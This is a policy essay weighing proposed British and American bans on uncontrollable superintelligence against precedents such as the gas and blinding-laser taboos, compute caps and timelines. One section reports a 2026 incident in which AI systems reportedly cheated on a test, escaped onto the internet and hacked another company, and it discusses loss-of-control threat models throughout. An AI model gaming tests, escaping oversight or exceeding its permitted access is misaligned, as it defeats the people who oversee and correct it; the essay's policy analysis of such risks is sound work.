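| British bill | Loss of control: power to defeat the authorities | Nobody can test for it safely |
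| American bill | Capability: matching or exceeding people | May already cover existing models |
| Casar's narrower idea | Self-improvement | No agreed amount of AI help that counts |
| Data centre bill | Computing power: new buildings | Leaves existing data centres running |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Computing power: 10²⁴ operations | Better methods need less computing |
| Aguirre's cap | Computing power: 10²⁷ operations | The same |

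The British bill would also require the government to seek a treaty that bans superintelligence, restricts the steps towards it and provides for inspections. Countries that joined the treaty could take measures to make others join. The bill leaves the treaty's definition of superintelligence to negotiators, who would need one that is not based on threats to the British police.

### The British government's refusal

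The House of Lords debated an international moratorium on superintelligence in January, before Sobel's bill (Hansard, 2026). In September, more than 70 lawmakers wrote to Andy Burnham. They wanted Britain to build "a coalition of the willing". They came from the Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Scottish National parties, among others, and included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service (Stan, 2026, *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*).

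Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government had refused to support the bill three days before the date on the letter, though it left room for narrower measures on national security. Without government support, the bill will probably fail, since bills from individual members very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*.

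But ministers did not dismiss the danger. One had told Parliament in December 2025 that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025), and Burnham has since called for people always to keep control of AI. In Wiener's terms, the government accepts that the norm is valid but disputes its application.

### "Uncontrollable" is a word nobody applies to their own product

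The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* describes the American bill as a way to stop "AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control". But no developer claims to want such a machine, so every company could sign a pledge never to build one and carry on as before. A company that did build one could say it had expected to keep control, whereas an army that fired chlorine shells could not plausibly say it had expected them to contain something else.

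A more fundamental objection than hypocrisy is that people may learn a system is uncontrollable only when they fail to control it, after the rule has already failed to stop them from building it.

The British bill would partly solve this problem by punishing recklessness as well as intent. A court would ask whether there was a substantial risk of creating a superintelligence, and whether a reasonable person with the same expertise would have gone ahead. Nobody would need to prove what the finished system would have done, just as drunk driving is an offence whether or not the driver crashes. But most people with the relevant expertise work for the companies, so if all the companies are racing, going ahead may look reasonable by this standard.

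Legislators could instead drop the word "uncontrollable" and forbid all superintelligence, as both bills broadly do. This rule is simpler, but it would also mean giving up controllable superintelligence. Alternatively, legislators could presume that every superintelligence is uncontrollable until its developer proves otherwise. The *Statement on Superintelligence* takes roughly this approach, which avoids discovering too late that a system is uncontrollable.

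### Testing the case against the precedents

**There is not yet a bright line for a taboo on uncontrollable superintelligence.** People condemned the use of poison gas in any amount, whereas capability, computing power and self-improvement all come in degrees. Reason reports that the evaluation group METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because AI was helping with the research. It is hard to say when such help becomes self-improvement. *Architecture Without an Architect?* describes Maas as sceptical of banning AI techniques, which have many harmless uses, and more interested in regulating capabilities. Diplomats could still set a numerical limit, as governments do for speed. That might work well as law, but few people are horrified when a driver slightly exceeds the speed limit.

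**AI has caused very little visible harm so far.** The AI agents that broke into other organizations' systems in 2026 are not known to have killed anyone, whereas gas killed about 90,000 soldiers in the First World War. Campaigners against superintelligence want a ban before the worst harm can happen, so they have to rely on arguments and forecasts, while earlier campaigners had photographs of the harm.

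**There is some moral revulsion, but most of it is conditional.** Polls show plenty of worry, but most opponents would apparently accept superintelligence once it was proven safe. Supporters of a ban are trying to extend the revulsion behind an older taboo to superintelligence, as opponents of blinding lasers did with those weapons. Sanders and Casar compare the 20-year maximum sentence they propose to the penalties for illegally developing nuclear weapons. Stigma could also work without any law, if graduates refused to join AI companies and investors were ashamed to fund them, but there is little sign of this. Some current employees of AI companies endorsed the American bill, so there are moral doubts inside the industry, but they don't always make people leave.

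**The forgone benefit could be enormous.** This is the worst of the seven results, because among technologies restricted before they spread, restraint mostly held where people gave up little. Governments hope that superintelligence would bring cures, wealth and military power, but if it were uncontrollable, its owner might get none of these. How much people think they are giving up therefore depends on whether they believe the warnings, and those who most want the technology have the most reason to doubt them.

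Only a handful of companies, nearly all American or Chinese, could now make a serious attempt to build superintelligence. Of all the conditions, this one most favours a ban, but it may not last. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. At that rate, it would fall a hundredfold in less than four and a half years, for example from 10²⁷ operations to 10²⁵. A cap on computing power would have to keep falling to block models of the same capability.

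Huge data centres are hard to hide, but outsiders cannot see what the computers inside are doing. The British bill would let inspectors enter a company and run and test its AI system without the company's staff watching. With such powers, a government could probably detect a large project in its own country. It would have more trouble finding a small team that was using existing models to develop their successors, and no government today has this kind of access to companies in another country.

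**Great-power support is absent.** The United States rejects global governance of AI, and China supports it without accepting limits on itself. The American bill is unlikely to pass Congress, though Casar thinks a narrower one might attract Republicans. The best reason to expect a change is that the great powers may come to see the ban as in their own interest. Governments kept nuclear weapons because they could aim them, but Sobel argues in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* that a superintelligence would be a "threat actor in its own right", as dangerous to the country that built it as to everyone else.

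The taboo against gas weapons also developed under imperfect conditions, so these verdicts do not rule out a taboo against building uncontrollable superintelligence. But the campaign for one is weakest on great-power support and on the benefits given up by not building it, and one of these would need to change.

### The arguments for and against a ban

In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Andrea Miotti (2026), who heads ControlAI, argues that governments should act before there is another warning. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, the first failure could also be the last, so regulators cannot rely on learning from accidents as they usually do. The strongest reply is that this reasoning could justify banning almost anything that someone can imagine ending badly. Miotti's supporters can answer that few other products have leading makers who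 warn that theirs might cause human extinction.

In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre tries to make the sacrifice smaller. He argues that the danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system, and that people could get most of the benefits from AI tools with only one or two of these, such as a program that designs drugs but cannot act on its own. This is the campaigners' most useful argument, because it addresses the condition they do worst on. But companies earn money by making AI more general and autonomous, and customers can often turn a capable tool into an agent by connecting it to other software. A country that keeps its tools passive could also lose to a rival that uses agents, at least in war or finance.

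Governments banned gas shells and human cloning before either existed. The best-known slogan against banning superintelligence, that nobody can ban what does not exist, is therefore wrong if taken literally. Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, defends the slogan in *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, published in Persuasion.

Kaplan's more serious argument is that no test separates today's AI from superintelligence, or research that leads there from research that does not, so a ban would have to stop all advanced AI research. He also criticizes Miotti's idea of using satellites to look for large data centres, because such buildings could equally be used to mine bitcoin or stream films. He is right about satellites, but an inspector inside the building would do better, since bitcoin miners use specialized chips that cannot train AI models. The lack of a test is a harder problem,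 and the difference between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ suggests that even supporters of a ban have not solved it.

Kaplan adds that AI could help against pandemics, asteroids and road accidents, which kill more than a million people a year. But he also says AI is already transforming research across Stanford without superintelligence. If so, people could give up superintelligence and still keep many of AI's benefits. His case against a ban therefore depends on the claim that it could not be limited to superintelligence.

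Yann LeCun objects to the premise. He has long argued that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, that engineers can build limits into a system's objectives, and that regulating superintelligence now is like writing rules for jet airliners in 1925. The comparison has weakened since he made it in 2023, because AI now does much of the work of improving AI. Regulators also wrote much of aviation law after crashes, which society survived and could learn from, but it might not survive losing control of a superintelligence. His point about domination is stronger, though a system that does not seek power can still be dangerous if it will break rules to finish its task.

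### Were the break-ins of 2026 a shock?

*Architecture Without an Architect?* argues that major change in international institutions requires a crisis. Its examples include the League of Nations and the United Nations, which each followed a world war, and the chemical weapons taboo. However, Price's history of gas gives much of the credit for that taboo to a declaration made fifteen years before the First World War, and blinding lasers were banned without a disaster.

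The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 gave campaigners an example to cite. Sobel called it an "early warning shot". Sanders and Casar cited recent hackings by "rogue" models when they announced their bill, according to Slashdot's *Bernie Sanders Proposes Artificial Superintelligence Ban Amid Rogue AI Hackings* (2026). But the Lords had debated a moratorium six months before the intrusion, and the data centre bill of March had already quoted the call to prohibit superintelligence. The incident probably strengthened an existing campaign and got it a hearing from prime ministers.

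Whether a shock creates a taboo also depends on how people interpret it. In Sobel's account, AI systems looked for ways to cheat on a test, escaped onto the internet and hacked another company. Kaplan stresses that OpenAI had switched off safeguards and told the system to attempt advanced attacks, and that the system then finished its task and reported the results. These accounts are compatible, but Sobel's emphasizes the machine's escape and Kaplan's the engineers' carelessness. Even Hiroshima did not create a taboo immediately, since most Americans approved of the atomic bombings in 1945, and the taboo emerged only after years of argument about what the bombings meant.

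Small incidents could work against the norm. If AI agents break into companies every few months and nothing terrible follows, people may come to see the break-ins as an ordinary nuisance, like computer viruses. Generals and spies may also notice how good the agents are at breaking in. So far the incidents have sped up talk, declarations and draft laws, but no government is known to have stopped a training run because of them.

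### Is there enough time?

The table compares how long earlier norms took to form with the time that may be left. A British minister told the Lords in February that some experts think AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030 (Hansard, 2026), and several forecasters have since moved their predicted dates earlier.

| Subject | Starting point | Later point | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's suffrage | Seneca Falls, 1848 | About a third of states, 1930 | 82 |
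| Gas | Hague declaration, 1899 | Geneva Protocol, 1925 | 26 |
| Nuclear weapons | Hiroshima, 1945 | An official calls their use "virtually unthinkable", 1967 | 22 |
| Blinding lasers | Swedish and Swiss proposal, 1986 | Protocol, 1995 | 9 |
| Landmines | International campaign founded, 1992 | Ottawa treaty, 1997 | 5 |
| Autonomous weapons | Campaign founded, 2012 | No treaty by late 2026 | 14 so far |
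| Superintelligence | *Statement on Superintelligence*, 2025 | Possible arrival, 2030 | 5 |

A true taboo on superintelligence by 2030 would be unprecedented. Of the cases discussed here, only the landmine treaty came about fast enough, and it succeeded by leaving out the great powers. The faster cases are mostly treaties, which governments can sign before anyone has internalized the norm behind them. Nuclear use took about two decades to become close to unthinkable for some American officials, and a president who did not share their view took office two years later.

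The deadline can move, though. Suppose superintelligence is three years away at the end of 2026, and even a weak agreement halves the speed of development from then on. Superintelligence would arrive at the end of 2032 instead of 2029. Those three extra years could allow a stronger agreement, which might add further delay. With poison gas, too, law came first and moral certainty developed around it. But if AI keeps speeding up its own development while campaigners negotiate, they will have less time.

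### Taboo, proof or fear

If governments hold back from building superintelligence, they could have different reasons. Under a taboo, officials would hardly consider building it. Under a norm of prior proof, they would think it wrong to go ahead until someone had shown that it was safe. They might also share no norm and hold back only out of fear. The three cases would look the same to outsiders until circumstances changed.

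| What changes | Taboo | Prior proof | Fear alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer offers strong evidence of safety | Governments still refuse | They let it proceed | They proceed if it pays |
| A rival starts to build | They condemn it and still refuse | They condemn it and demand proof | They probably race |
| Years pass without an accident | Little | They still want proof | They grow bolder |

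Fear is the least reliable of the three. OpenAI paused training after the July breach but released Astra about six weeks after disclosing the breach. The company may have had good technical reasons to think the problem was solved, but the episode suggests that alarm quickly gives way to commercial interests. In Roussel and colleagues' game-theoretic model, restraint also lasts only while states believe the danger is great enough.

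Requiring proof of safety first looks much more attainable than a taboo. It matches the *Statement on Superintelligence* and what most people seem to tell pollsters they want, and it lets a government stop without promising to stop forever. Oddly, both bills go further and come close to a taboo. The American one would ban superintelligence permanently, and the British one would not accept an intention to produce benefits as a defence.

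The weakness of requiring prior proof is that somebody has to decide what counts as proof. A government that wants the technology could appoint friendly judges or accept a lower standard, particularly if a rival were close behind. The norm against editing embryos has the same weakness. But as long as nobody can show that a superintelligence would stay under control, a norm of prior proof would, if applied honestly, forbid the same projects as a taboo would.
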